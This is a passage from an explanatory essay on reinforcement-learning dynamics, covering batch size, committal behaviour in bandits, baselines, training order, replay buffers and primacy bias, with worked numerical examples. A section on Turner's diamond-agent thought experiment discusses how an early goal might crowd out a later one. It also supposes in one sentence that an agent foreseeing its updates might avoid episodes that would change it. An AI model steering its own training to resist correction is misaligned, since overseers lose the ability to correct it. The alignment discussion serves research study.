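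The hypothesis doesn't depend on large batches. Chatterjee expects it to hold for small batches too, with the bias building up over successive updates, and batch size does not appear in the later paper's bound on how much worse a network does on new data. For reinforcement, the hypothesis predicts that a cue common to many rewarded episodes will be strengthened more than one-off cues whether updates are online or batched, which favours C almost as much as A.

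C may even do better than A if the true rule is harder to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates on small random batches. The network has to learn whether two inputs differ, but a single simpler input usually gives the right answer too. The network learns the simpler input first, and the proof gives an amount of data at which it still hasn't learned the real rule. The proof uses online updates on small batches, so updating often doesn't protect against a systematic shortcut.

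### Whether small batches lead to different solutions

A network can usually fit its data equally well with many settings of its weights, and gradient noise might influence which one it reaches.

Ghosh, Ha and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* that batch size can change what a one-neuron network learns when it is trained to reproduce its inputs. If the training examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights start at (0.1, 0.08), and every update uses both examples, the weights keep their original direction and grow to about (0.78, 0.62), a mixture of the two. If each update uses one example drawn at random, the weights end at (1, 0) or (0, 1). All these endpoints fit the data equally well. With more examples, any batch smaller than the whole dataset leads the weights to a single example. A batch of 99 out of 100 therefore leads to the same kind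 of endpoint as a batch of one, but at a different speed.

The network in the proof also appears to be an exception to Pope's argument that noise pushes both brains and networks towards flat settings, where small changes in the weights barely matter. Its full-batch solution is the flatter one by a common measure. One toy network doesn't refute the general pattern, which researchers have often observed in practice.

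Noise can also help to remove irrelevant cues. A network that starts with random weights has some weight on B before it has learned anything. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, studied what happens to such weights in a network's first layer. For networks without nonlinear units, they proved that one update multiplies a weight on an irrelevant input, on average, by

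1 − ηav − η²a²c²/(2b)

where η is the step size and b the batch size. The quantity v is the input's average squared value, c measures how much the input varies, and a depends on the later layers. The last term is absent when every update uses the whole dataset, and it grows as the batch gets smaller. Small batches therefore clear the first layer of irrelevant inputs faster. Experiments with nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. All the networks reached a similar error, because those trained on the full dataset could ignore the irrelevant inputs in later layers instead. The difference might matter when the inputs change, but it wouldn't show in the training score.

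Both proofs concern a fixed dataset that the learner goes through repeatedly. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images and text that they saw only once, and found no such advantage for small batches. The noisy updates followed roughly the path that noiseless training would have taken, and small batches helped only by requiring less computation per step. A reinforcement learner may also use each experience only once, but its policy determines what it experiences next, so the finding may not carry over. Replay buffers are closer to the repeated datasets in the proofs.

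Step size complicates all these comparisons. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links larger steps to less reliance on misleading correlates such as C. An experimenter who changes the batch but keeps the step size fixed may therefore mistake an effect of the step size for an effect of the batch.

### Experiments with batch size in reinforcement learning

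For years, researchers who built on DQN mostly kept its batch size of 32. *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro, 2023) found that smaller batches often worked better. Its experiments mainly used QR-DQN, a descendant of DQN that estimates a range of possible future rewards instead of one number. Reducing the batch size to 8 improved QR-DQN's scores on 38 of 60 Atari games, with an average improvement of 98% over all 60. With longer training, agents with large batches levelled off while those with small batches continued to improve.

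Plain DQN was the exception, benefiting from small batches only when the researchers added multi-step returns, which count several actual rewards before relying on a value estimate. Changing the step size did not make batches of 32 perform as well as batches of 8 or 16. Adding noise to the learning targets helped somewhat, though not in every game, so part of the benefit of small batches may come from noise, perhaps because it leads agents to try more actions.

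Averaging over fewer steps is probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers split each batch of 32 into four updates of 8, they saw no consistent gain. A smaller batch also makes the agent replay each stored step less often, and the researchers left the interaction between batch size and replay to future work. However, the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes earlier experiments on similar agents in which DQN, PPO and related methods learned just as well with batches of up to 2,048, given suitable step sizes.

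Recent experiments have mostly used language models, and in these the step size explains much of the apparent effect of batch size. Adam, the usual training method, divides each change to a parameter by the recent typical size of such changes. When noise dominates, averaging four times as many answers halves that typical size, so the systematic part of each step doubles. But the learner takes only a quarter as many steps for the same number of answers, so it moves half as far unless the step size also doubles. The step size should therefore grow with the square root of the batch size, which is known as the *square-root rule*.

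Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the rule on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter model. With batches of 512 to 8,192 answers per update, the learning curves stayed close together when plotted against the number of answers used. Batches of 16,384 and 32,768 needed 60% more answers to reach the same score. When they doubled a batch without changing the step size, the model needed 67% more answers. They also point out that models that perform equally well may have learned different policies. This matters here because when A and C agree, a model gets the same score whichever it follows.

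The rule held less well in experiments by Li, Quan and colleagues, who split each collected batch into eight updates. Their model needed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many answers to reach 15% accuracy when they collected 4,096 at a time instead of 512, and the gap grew with the step size. They attribute this to curvature, because fewer, longer steps overshoot more when the network's response bends. In another experiment, they removed a safeguard that limits how far the policy can move between batches, and training collapsed. The collapse came after 648 updates with the small batch and 56 to 80 with the large one, but after 30,000 to 50,000 answers in both cases. This would be expected if collapse depends on the total distance the policy has drifted, because many short steps can cover the same distance as a few long ones.

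How much to raise the step size for a larger batch varies with the task. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), the best step size for agents learning to communicate rose only eightfold as the batch grew from 1 to 500, whereas the square-root rule would give a factor of about 22. Some reported gains from large batches are also hard to interpret. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a detection score rose from 0.18 to 0.81 when the batch grew from 128 to 1,024, but at an equal number of updates, the larger batch would also use eight times as much data.

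Batch size can also change during training. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) proposes small batches while the policy is changing quickly and larger ones as it settles. Li, Quan and colleagues tried a similar schedule, and its results came close to those of their best fixed batch size.

*AsyncWebRL* (2026) is the only one of these works to check whether particular behaviours appear at different batch sizes. It trained agents to operate websites with batches of 32 and 128. The agents trained with the smaller batch improved faster at first and more erratically, but after about ten hours the scores were level. The same dispositions formed at both sizes: the agents' choices became less varied, they took fewer steps per task, and they wrote more text at each step. The paper attributes these tendencies to the training objective. However, the two batch sizes differ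 only by a factor of four, and neither is close to updating after every episode.

### Rare but important episodes

An average gives each of N episodes a weight of 1/N, so one rare event has little immediate effect. Suppose the woman enjoys 99 buns, each with an advantage of +2, and the hundredth makes her ill, with an advantage of −100. The average is +0.98, and a batched learner becomes slightly more likely to visit the bakery. An online learner with large steps might never go back. If the illness were worth −300, the average would be −1.02 and the batched learner would start to avoid the bakery as well. The average therefore counts a rare event according to both how often it happens and how bad it is.

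Other ways of combining episodes can discard the effect of the woman's illness. Chatterjee and Zielinski tried replacing the average gradient with the median for each parameter. In their four-example case, this removes every feature found in only one example and keeps the shared one, which helps prevent memorising. But the median of the woman's hundred advantages is +2 however ill she gets. Limits on the size of an update, like the one in Stream-X, have a similar but milder effect.

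Batch size also determines how regularly rare events appear. If something happens once in 1,000 episodes, about 90% of batches of 100 don't contain it, and the rest usually give it a weight of 1/100. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten cases and gives them a small, steady share of the update. Over a long run with small steps, the event's total contribution is much the same for either batch size.

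Rare episodes gain influence as training goes on, because episodes that the learner already handles well produce almost no gradient. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) raises this as an objection to the coherent gradients argument that shared gradients dominate. It argues that this holds only at the very start of training, and that a small set of difficult examples has a strong influence afterwards. Chatterjee's own measurements partly support the objection. When a quarter or half of the labels were scrambled, the digits with scrambled labels soon contributed more to the gradient than the correctly labeled ones.

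In the arrow example, the difficult episodes are the 5% in which C misleads. The table shows how often the agent chooses correctly after the same 10,000 episodes, ignoring sampling noise.

| Updates | Step size | Correct when A and C agree | Correct when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 batches of 100 | 1 | Over 99% | 87% |
| 10 batches of 1,000 | 1 | 94% | 56% |
| 10 batches of 1,000 | 10 | Over 99% | 87% |

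With the same step size, larger batches leave the agent much more dependent on C. Raising the step size in proportion removes the difference.

After 1,000 updates of step size 1, the agent is right about 99% of the time even when C misleads. But C's weight has settled near 1.5 rather than returning to zero, while A's has grown to about 6. If arrow A then disappears, the agent still goes the way C points about 82% of the time.

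## How early updates can settle which habit wins

Unlike the agent with the three arrows, most learners influence what they experience next, because each update changes how they behave. Suppose a second bakery, to the right of the corner, has better buns than the one on the left. If the woman's first few visits to the left-hand bakery make her turn left more often, she will learn more about that bakery and less about the other, and her later updates will reflect this.

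A learner that trains on a fixed dataset has no such loop. A misleading example may push it the wrong way, but it still sees the other examples, which push it back. Inside the loop, a misleading experience can also prevent the experiences that would have corrected it.

### Two arms and a low baseline

Chung and colleagues studied the loop in *bandit* problems, named after the slot machine. A bandit has one situation and several actions, called arms, each with its own reward. In their simplest case the better arm always pays 1 and the worse arm always pays 0. A single parameter θ sets the probability p of drawing the better arm:

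p = 1/(1 + e^−θ)

With a baseline of −1, both arms have a positive advantage, +2 for the better arm and +1 for the worse, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whichever arm it draws. Chung and colleagues call this *committal behaviour*. A high baseline has the opposite effect, since most rewards fall below it and the learner becomes less likely to repeat the arm it has just drawn.

They used the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes behaviour instead of by how much it changes the parameters. In this bandit it divides the ordinary update by p(1 − p), which gives

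- after the better arm: θ ← θ + 2α/p
- after the worse arm: θ ← θ − α/(1 − p)

Suppose the step size α is 1 and θ starts at −1, a value at which the learner has a 73% chance of drawing the worse arm. The chance that it draws the worse arm forever is the product of the chances of the worse arm at each draw, given that all earlier draws were of that arm.

| Draw | θ before the draw | Chance of the worse arm | Chance that every draw so far was the worse arm |
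|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | −2.37 | 91.4% | 66.8% |
| 3 | −3.46 | 97.0% | 64.8% |
| 4 | −4.49 | 98.9% | 64.1% |
| 5 | −5.50 | 99.6% | 63.8% |

The product levels off at about 0.64 because the individual chances approach 100% quickly, so in nearly two thirds of runs the learner never finds out that the other arm is better. Even if it starts with an equal chance of drawing either arm, it has a 41% chance of only ever drawing the worse one.

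With a step size of 0.1, the chance of drawing the worse arm rises only from 73% to 76% and then 78% over the first three draws. The learner therefore has many more opportunities to try the better arm, and the chance that it draws the worse arm every time falls to about 5%. These figures slightly understate the risk of settling on the worse arm, because they leave out runs in which the learner draws the better arm at some point and still ends up on the worse one. Chung and colleagues proved that, with a fixed baseline below zero, the chance of drawing the worse arm forever is above zero for any step size. In their simulations of 200 draws, the share of runs that settled on the worse arm rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased.

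On average, an update raises θ by 1, towards the better arm, whatever the current value of θ. Before the second draw in the table, for example, the learner has a 91.4% chance of lowering θ by 1.09 and an 8.6% chance of raising it by about 23. But most runs that start badly never receive the rare, large increase that keeps the average positive. An argument about what the average gradient reinforces can therefore be correct and still fail to predict what a particular learner will do.

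### Equal noise, different outcomes

Chung and colleagues tested whether noise explains these failures, since baselines are usually used to reduce noise. They used a bandit whose three arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. At the start, the learner drew the worst arm about 88% of the time, the middle one 12% and the best one less than 1%. Each policy has a baseline that minimizes the variance of the natural gradient. Moving the baseline the same distance above or below that value raises the variance equally, so the researchers could compare two equally noisy baselines.

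When the minimum-variance baseline was lowered by a half, the learner quickly settled on a single arm, which in some of the fifteen runs was the middle one. When it was raised by a half, all fifteen runs reached the best arm, though sometimes slowly. With the baseline unchanged, some runs also got stuck on the middle arm.

The outcome depended on which arms had positive advantages. A baseline of 0.5 gives the middle arm an advantage of +0.2, so drawing it makes the learner more likely to draw it again. A baseline of 0.85 gives the three arms advantages of +0.15, −0.15 and −0.85, so every draw makes the best arm more likely. Chung and colleagues proved that a baseline between the two highest rewards leads to the best arm with probability 1, even where the minimum-variance baseline can fail. However, choosing such a baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards in advance.

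The researchers found a similar pattern in a small simulated building with four rooms. The agent started in one room, the two adjacent rooms held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room held one worth 1. With low baselines, the agent stopped varying its behaviour sooner and tended to get stuck. At the lowest baseline, it settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With high baselines, it earned more but kept trying so many alternatives that it never fully settled on the best route. The researchers computed the exact value of every action for these updates, so errors in the agent's value estimates cannot explain the difference.

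### What a batch prevents

If θ is −1, the chance that a batch of 32 contains no draw of the better arm is 0.731³², or about 0.00004, compared with 0.73 for a single draw. But the batch uses 32 times as much data per update, so a fairer comparison gives each learner 32 draws in all.

| Learner | Chance that its first 32 draws all miss the better arm |
|---|---|
| Online, step size 1 | 64% |
| Online, step size 0.1 | 5% |
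| Online, step size 1/32 | 0.2% |
| One batch of 32 | 0.004% |

Much of the protection from batching comes from small steps, which an online learner can also take. Some of it comes from keeping the policy fixed during each batch, because even with a step size of 1/32, an online learner becomes less likely to try the better arm each time it draws the worse one.

The averaged natural gradient favours the worse arm if four or fewer of the batch's 32 draws are of the better arm. This happens in about 4% of first batches, whereas 73% of first single draws push the learner the wrong way. A batched learner usually starts in the right direction and usually has a chance to recover if it doesn't.

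A batch helps much less once a habit is strong. If the learner draws the better arm only 1% of the time, about 72% of its batches of 32 draws won't include it, which is almost the same as the chance of missing it with one draw at the start. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that their proofs of failure for single draws also hold for a batch of any fixed size, so batching lowers the risk of early commitment but doesn't remove it.

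### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues turned committal behaviour into a number. Imagine that a learner draws the same action a at every step, and let πₜ(a) be the probability that it gives to that action after t steps. The *committal rate* of the learning method on that action is

κ(a) = the supremum of all α ≥ 0 for which tᵅ(1 − πₜ(a)) stays bounded

Here α is an exponent, not the step size. The rate κ describes how quickly the total probability of the other actions shrinks toward zero. If it shrinks like 1/t, κ is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, as in the two-armed example, κ is infinite, and if it doesn't shrink to zero, κ is 0.

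The dividing line is at 1. If the chance of trying something else at step t is 1/t, starting from the second step, the chance of never having done so by step T is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/T) = 1/T

which falls to zero as T grows, so the learner will eventually try something else. If the chance is 1/t² instead, the same product never falls below one half. Mei and colleagues proved that a method can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action. The condition isn't sufficient, though. A learner that never changes has a committal rate of 0 and never learns anything.

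The ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. In the two-armed example, its update after drawing the worse arm is −αp, so its steps shrink as the better arm becomes less likely. From the same start, with a step size of 1, the chance that the policy has drawn only the worse arm is about 2% after 100 draws and 0.2% after 1,000, and keeps falling towards zero. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary gradient ends up at the better arm in this bandit. But they also found that, with a negative baseline, it could remain near the worse arm for a long time.

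The results differ again when a learner can use the exact average gradient, which no real learner has.

| Method | With the exact average gradient | With one sampled action per update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Reaches the best action, with a shortfall in reward that shrinks like 1/t | Reaches the best action, sometimes very slowly |
| Natural policy gradient, no baseline | Reaches it exponentially fast | Can settle on a worse action forever |
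| Natural policy gradient, baseline equal to the policy's expected reward | Reaches it exponentially fast | Reaches it, with a shortfall that shrinks like 1/t |

Mei and colleagues argue that this is a general trade-off. For a broad class of methods that can't distinguish good actions from bad ones in advance, learning faster than 1/t means accepting some chance of permanent failure. They suggest that this is why popular algorithms such as PPO, which researchers often interpret as a form of natural gradient, can succeed with one random starting point and fail with another. As a remedy, they suggest training several learners separately and keeping the best, which an animal can't do because it has only one life to learn from. In the two-armed example with a step size of 1, ten separate learners would all get stuck only about 1% of the time.

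The explanation of PPO's failures is plausible but untested. The proofs of failure don't cover PPO's limit on how far each batch can change the policy, or the value estimate it normally uses as a baseline. They also assume that each action always gives the same reward. The proofs are mainly for bandits, although Mei and colleagues extend them to problems with a limited number of separate situations.

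### Why a value estimate helps

The last row of the table comes from *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), which shows how a baseline can make the natural gradient converge again. The baseline is the current policy's average reward. Suppose the learner in the three-armed bandit draws the middle arm, worth 0.7, 99% of the time and the worst arm the other 1%. Its expected reward is 0.693, so drawing the middle arm again has an advantage of only 0.007. With a fixed baseline of −1, the advantage would be 1.7.

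The more firmly the learner settles on an action, the less it gains from repeating it. Its parameter for that action therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of draws, and the chance of trying something else shrinks no faster than 1/t. Eventually the learner draws the best arm and receives a large update, because that arm's advantage is 0.3 and the natural gradient divides by the arm's small probability. As the expected reward rises above 0.7, the middle arm's advantage becomes negative and the learner begins to abandon it.

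This baseline rescues the learner by weakening the reinforcement of actions that already give the expected reward. Noise reduction can't explain the rescue, because the variance of the natural gradient is unbounded with or without the baseline. A similar process could protect people from premature habits, if dopamine follows the reward-prediction error. For example, a woman who gets exactly the bun she expected would receive no further reinforcement for going to that bakery.

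The guarantee has practical limits. In one simulation with twenty actions, the best action had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95, with individual rewards varying widely. The learner started with an 88% preference for the second best and took about 8 million updates to switch. Over a lifetime, or a training run of ordinary length, the preference would have looked stable. The proof also assumes that the baseline is the policy's true expected reward, but real learners have to estimate it and may do so badly, especially early on. For problems with several situations, the proof assumes that episodes can start in any of them.

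Another way out of the loop is to collect experience with a policy other than the one being trained. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient reaches the best arm with any bounded baseline if the learner samples every action often enough and corrects for how often it samples each one. The smallest sampling probability may shrink over time, but it must do so more slowly than 1/√t. In the bakery example, the woman could take a random turn on a few mornings a month and give more weight to what she finds on the turns she rarely takes. This is one reason off-policy data can sometimes protect a learner from its early habits, provided the data include the alternatives.

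### Whether the order of experience matters in large networks

Bandits have a separate parameter for each action and no real goals. AI safety researchers disagree about whether large networks show a similar effect, in which a goal that forms early could keep a later one from developing.

The shard theorist Alex Turner thinks early updates might settle which disposition wins. In a training plan he proposed as a thought experiment, the designers first reward an agent for getting near diamonds, until it has a goal concerning diamonds. Only later does the agent learn how the designers calculate its reward. By then, its interest in diamonds already earns nearly all the available reward, so further updates do little to build a new goal of obtaining reward itself. Researchers call this *gradient starvation*, where one disposition already produces the right behaviour and so the alternatives receive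 almost no gradient.

One tentative reply is that a large network changes almost linearly during training. Each weight moves only slightly, and a given experience pushes the network in much the same direction whether it comes early or late. All the candidate dispositions would then be present from the start, and training would adjust their relative strengths. *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* formalizes this idea by showing that a network whose weights have moved only a short distance from their starting point behaves like a weighted combination of many fixed classifiers. If learning only multiplied each classifier's weight in the combination by how well it fit each example, the order of the examples would make no difference, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. But the result relies on an approximation that holds only near the starting point.

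*The training example Lie bracket* works out how much order matters in a single pair of updates. If v₁(θ) and v₂(θ) are the directions in which two examples push the weights, learning from the first and then the second gives a different result from the reverse order. To a close approximation, the difference is

α² (Dv₂·v₁ − Dv₁·v₂)

where Dv₂·v₁ is the change in the second example's push after a small movement in the direction of the first. The main effect of each update is proportional to α and doesn't depend on the order, so with small steps the difference is relatively tiny.

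Suppose one lesson pulls a single weight towards 1 and another pulls it towards −1, each by a fraction α of the remaining distance. If the weight starts at 0 and α is 0.05, the first lesson followed by the second leaves the weight at −0.0025, and the reverse order leaves it at +0.0025. With 100 repetitions of the first lesson followed by 100 of the second, the weight ends at about −0.99, or about +0.99 if the order is reversed. The small effects of order in each pair of updates add up when all of one kind of experience comes before all of the other, but mostly cancel when the experiences are well mixed, as they are inside a large random batch.

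In this example the later lesson wins, so order can matter without giving early goals an advantage. *The training example Lie bracket* calculates the difference that order makes for pairs of examples in a real network, and finds it larger for features that the network's training objective modelled badly. This is evidence that order measurably affects a network's predictions, but it doesn't show whether early or late goals last.

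The three arrows provide a more direct test of starvation. The agent's preference for right over left is the weighted sum of the arrows, so it is exactly linear in the weights, as the reply to Turner requires. Suppose arrow A, which determines the reward, is hidden for about the first 120 updates of step size 1. Arrow C agrees with A in 95% of episodes, and by the end of those updates the agent follows C 99% of the time. Ignoring sampling noise, once A appears the agent needs about 1,190 updates before it chooses correctly in 87% of the episodes where A and C disagree. An agent that sees both arrows from the start needs about 100.

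The early habit wins for so long because of the loop. If q is the agent's probability of choosing correctly, the average gradient from an episode is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 50% but only about 0.01 when q is either 99% or 1%. When the arrows agree, the agent has almost nothing to correct. When they disagree, it nearly always follows C, and each mistake barely changes the probability of an action that has become so likely. The agent would learn much more from the correct action, but it takes that action only once in 100 such episodes.

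If a teacher showed the agent the right action each time, the gradient would be 1 − q, which is large when the agent is confidently wrong. The agent with the early habit would then need about 130 updates, and the agent without it about 75. So the order of experience matters far more when the agent learns from the results of its own choices, even though the network is equally linear in both cases. The reply to Turner allowed for something like this when it suggested that its linear picture might fit language models better than reinforcement learning.

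In Turner's story, diamonds correspond to C and the actual source of the reward corresponds to A. His critics point out that designers will sometimes make mistakes, such as rewarding the agent for a convincing piece of glass. A disposition to pursue whatever the designers reward would succeed in those episodes too, so it would receive slightly more reinforcement than the interest in diamonds. The arrow example partly supports both sides, because the early disposition deprives its rival of reinforcement but only delays the rival's success.

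The delay can be long. If the arrows disagreed in 1% of episodes instead of 5%, the agent would need about 6,000 updates. If they still disagreed in 5% of episodes but the habit grew until the agent followed C 99.9% of the time, it would need about 10,200 updates. Training might well end before then, and an agent that can foresee its own updates might avoid the episodes that would change it.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large networks. Their features change during training, so a later experience might change what an early goal refers to instead of creating a competing goal. Strict linearity is also hard to reconcile with the curvature that Li, Quan and colleagues used to explain their language model's slower learning with large batches. A good test would give two groups of agents the same experiences in a different order, train them until they earned equal reward, and then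 put them in situations where the two possible goals lead to different actions. Without the last step, the two groups could look identical even if one pursued diamonds and the other pursued whatever its designers rewarded.

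## Replay buffers and habits that depend on a fixed routine

An agent that follows arrow C 99% of the time seldom makes the choices that would correct this habit. But it made many of them before the habit formed, and it can still learn from them if a replay buffer has kept them. The buffer therefore makes what the agent learns from depend less on its current behavior. How much less depends mostly on how long old experiences stay in the buffer.

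### Storing, sampling and discarding

Experience replay comes from Lin (1992), *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. Lin's simulated agent had to find food among obstacles and moving enemies. Lin thought it wasteful that ordinary learning methods used each experience once and then discarded it, because some experiences are rare and others, such as injuries, are harmful to repeat. His agent stored each step as four items (the situation, the action, the next situation and the reward) and later replayed it to the learning algorithm as if it had just happened.

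Replay also moves credit faster. Suppose the woman walks from the corner to the bakery's street, then to its door, and then gets her bun. Each update changes only the value estimate for the situation she has just left. The first walk therefore raises the estimate for the door, the second raises it for the street, and the third raises it for the corner. If she replays the first walk backwards from the bun, the credit reaches the corner in a single pass, so she can form a preference there two walks earlier than she would without replay. Lin used this reverse order.

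Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined replay with a deep network to make DQN, which beat earlier learning programs on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. DQN learns a value estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. In this first version, every step followed the same cycle:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, or sometimes a random one.
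2. It stores the step in the buffer and deletes the oldest entry if the buffer is full.
3. It draws 32 stored steps at random.
4. For each of them, it computes the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the best value it expects from the next situation, and moves Q(s, a) towards that target.

The buffer held the latest million frames of a run of 10 million. The agent reuses each step about the same number of times whatever the buffer's size. If a full buffer holds N steps and the agent draws 32 at a time, each step has a chance of about 32/N of being in any one draw and stays for N draws, so the agent uses it about 32 times. A larger buffer spreads this reuse over a longer period, so each batch mixes the behaviour of more past policies.

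### What random sampling changes

Successive frames of a game look almost the same, so a batch of consecutive steps contains much less information than its size suggests. Suppose the gradients of neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.95 again for each further step between them. The average of 32 consecutive steps is then about as noisy as the average of 1.6 independent ones. The average of 32 steps drawn at random from a large buffer is about 4.5 times less noisy, because those steps are nearly independent.

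Mnih and colleagues also wanted to weaken the loop between behaviour and data. If moving left is the best action, most new experience comes from the left side of the screen. When the best action switches to moving right, the data switch as well, and the value estimates can swing back and forth, get stuck or grow without limit. Random sampling from a large buffer smooths these changes. *Learning to Play* (2026) likewise explains that replay helps keep an agent from getting stuck in one area of a game. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replay brings training closer to supervised learning, where the examples don't depend on what the learner does.

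But random sampling affects only the updates. If the woman turns left every morning, every new record is of a left turn, and in time the buffer will contain nothing else.

### Sampling surprising steps more often

DQN's first buffer gave every stored step the same chance, and Mnih and colleagues suggested that it might be better to favour the steps from which the agent could learn most. In the method of *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), the chance of drawing step i depends on its latest reward-prediction error δᵢ:

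P(i) = |δᵢ|^ω / Σₖ |δₖ|^ω

The exponent ω sets how strongly a step's error affects its chance of being drawn, and ω = 0 gives every step the same chance. Suppose a buffer holds 1,000 steps, of which ten have an error of 5 and the rest an error of 0.1. With ω = 1, the ten high-error steps make up 34% of the draws instead of 1%. DQN scored higher with prioritized replay than with uniform sampling on 41 of 49 Atari games.

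Agents that use the method usually also shrink the updates from steps they draw more often. If they correct fully, the average update is the same as with uniform sampling, and the only difference is that rare steps contribute more regularly and through smaller updates. If they correct partially, surprising steps have more influence than their frequency alone would give them.

An agent that relies on arrow C makes its worst predictions when A and C disagree, so prioritising badly predicted episodes would help it learn from those cases. It would also make the agent replay accidents, such as a morning when the woman fell ill after eating a perfectly good bun. Prioritising can't recover an experience that the agent has already deleted.

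### Learning from actions that the policy no longer takes

Suppose the woman now always turns right, but she remembers ten good mornings at the left-hand bakery. Each time she replays one of them, her estimate for turning left moves closer to what those buns were worth. If it overtakes her estimate for turning right, she will switch to the left-hand bakery without going back there first. Q-learning, which DQN uses, allows this because it keeps a separate estimate for each action and can update it even if the current policy wouldn't choose that action.

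Lin saw a risk in replaying actions that the agent would no longer choose. One of his two basic methods estimated the value of a situation as a whole, so replaying a bad choice lowered the estimate even after the agent had stopped making it. Q-learning with a separate table entry for each action avoids this problem, but in a network an update for one action or situation can change the estimates for others. Lin therefore skipped any stored action that the current policy would choose with less than a certain probability. A threshold of 0.2 worked best for the first method. Q-learning did about equally well with thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, but badly without a threshold.

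Actions that are missing from the buffer cause a different problem. The target in DQN's update uses the highest estimate for the next situation, even if the agent has never tried that action. Suppose the woman learns only from a neighbour's diary, which records many left turns and buns worth 6. If she guesses 9 for turning right, that guess enters the target for every step that leads to the corner. If she could walk there herself, she would soon find out that she was wrong, but with only the diary she would go on preferring a turn it doesn't record.

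In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) found this error in simulations of a one-legged hopping robot. They trained two agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same stored data, but only one controlled the robot and produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent that learned only from an expert's behaviour soon came to prefer actions the expert hadn't taken.

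The experiment with two agents is unusually relevant to schedules because both agents had the same rewards, experiences and algorithm. They ended up with different policies because only one could test its own mistaken estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues also point out that DQN and similar agents explore only mildly, so they normally train on data close to their current behaviour. An ordinary buffer is therefore less off-policy than its name suggests, which helps it work but limits the variety of its data.

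### Primacy bias

If an agent never deletes experiences from its replay buffer, it uses early ones more often than late ones. After 1,000,000 steps with 32 random draws per step, it will have used its 1,000th experience about 220 times and its 500,000th about 22 times. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that heavy reuse can make an agent fit its first experiences so closely that it fails to learn from later ones. They named this the *primacy bias*, after a similar tendency in people.

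In their most extreme test, Nikishin and colleagues had an agent collect 100 steps of experience with a simulated four-legged robot, then made 100,000 updates on those steps before normal training began. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps. An agent also performed poorly in a second test, which used nine updates for every new step and was closer to ordinary practice. When the researchers gave its buffer to a newly initialised agent, the new agent learned quickly. The failing agent had enough good data but couldn't use them, whereas the learner stuck on the worse arm of the bandit never obtained the data it needed.

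As a remedy, the researchers periodically reset some or all of the network to random weights and kept the buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656 out of 1,000. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the score. Resets also helped an Atari agent that already used prioritised replay.

On a task where the bias did no harm, the score fell after each reset and returned to its old level within a few thousand steps. When the researchers also emptied the buffer, performance was much worse. These results suggest that a disposition can outlast the weights that produced it, because the stored experiences can rebuild it. But the agent may have regained its score without returning to the same way of acting.

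Nikishin and colleagues' explanation may be only partly right. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the first test on an easier task, with 1,000 steps of experience and up to 100,000 updates. The agent's value estimates grew enormously, even for steps in the buffer. Those estimates should have been accurate if the agent had merely fitted its early data too closely. The growth probably began with overestimates for untried actions, like the woman's guess of 9, and the training method then amplified them.

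The agents in this replication could usually learn again, but took a long time to unlearn the inflated estimates. When Hussing and colleagues limited the size of the network's internal signals, the estimates stayed at a sensible level and the agent learned as soon as normal training started. The same runaway growth could begin at any point in ordinary training with many updates per step.

More severe cases might still be permanent, since the task was easier and the set of early data larger. Even so, primacy bias is weaker evidence for lasting early habits than its name suggests. An agent with absurd value estimates may have lost most of its ability to learn rather than kept the preferences it formed first.

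### When a routine hides a cue

On weekdays a woman turns left at the corner to go to her office, and on Saturdays she turns right to go to the market. At first she checks the calendar. After some months she stops thinking about which day it is as she walks, because she is only ever on the left-hand street on weekdays. One Saturday, roadworks send her down the left-hand street, and she walks to the office instead of the market.

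Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, study this kind of mistake in artificial agents. They call its cause *policy confounding*, a false correlation between cues and reward that exists only because the agent keeps following the same routine. In their main example, the Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to remember it to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent always sees its location. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

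While the agent is still wandering, its location is not a reliable guide to the signal. Later it settles on one path for green and another for purple. From the second step onwards, it can identify the correct goal from its location alone and ignore the signal without losing reward. Suau and colleagues then test it in a maze where a patch of ice makes it slide from one path to the other.

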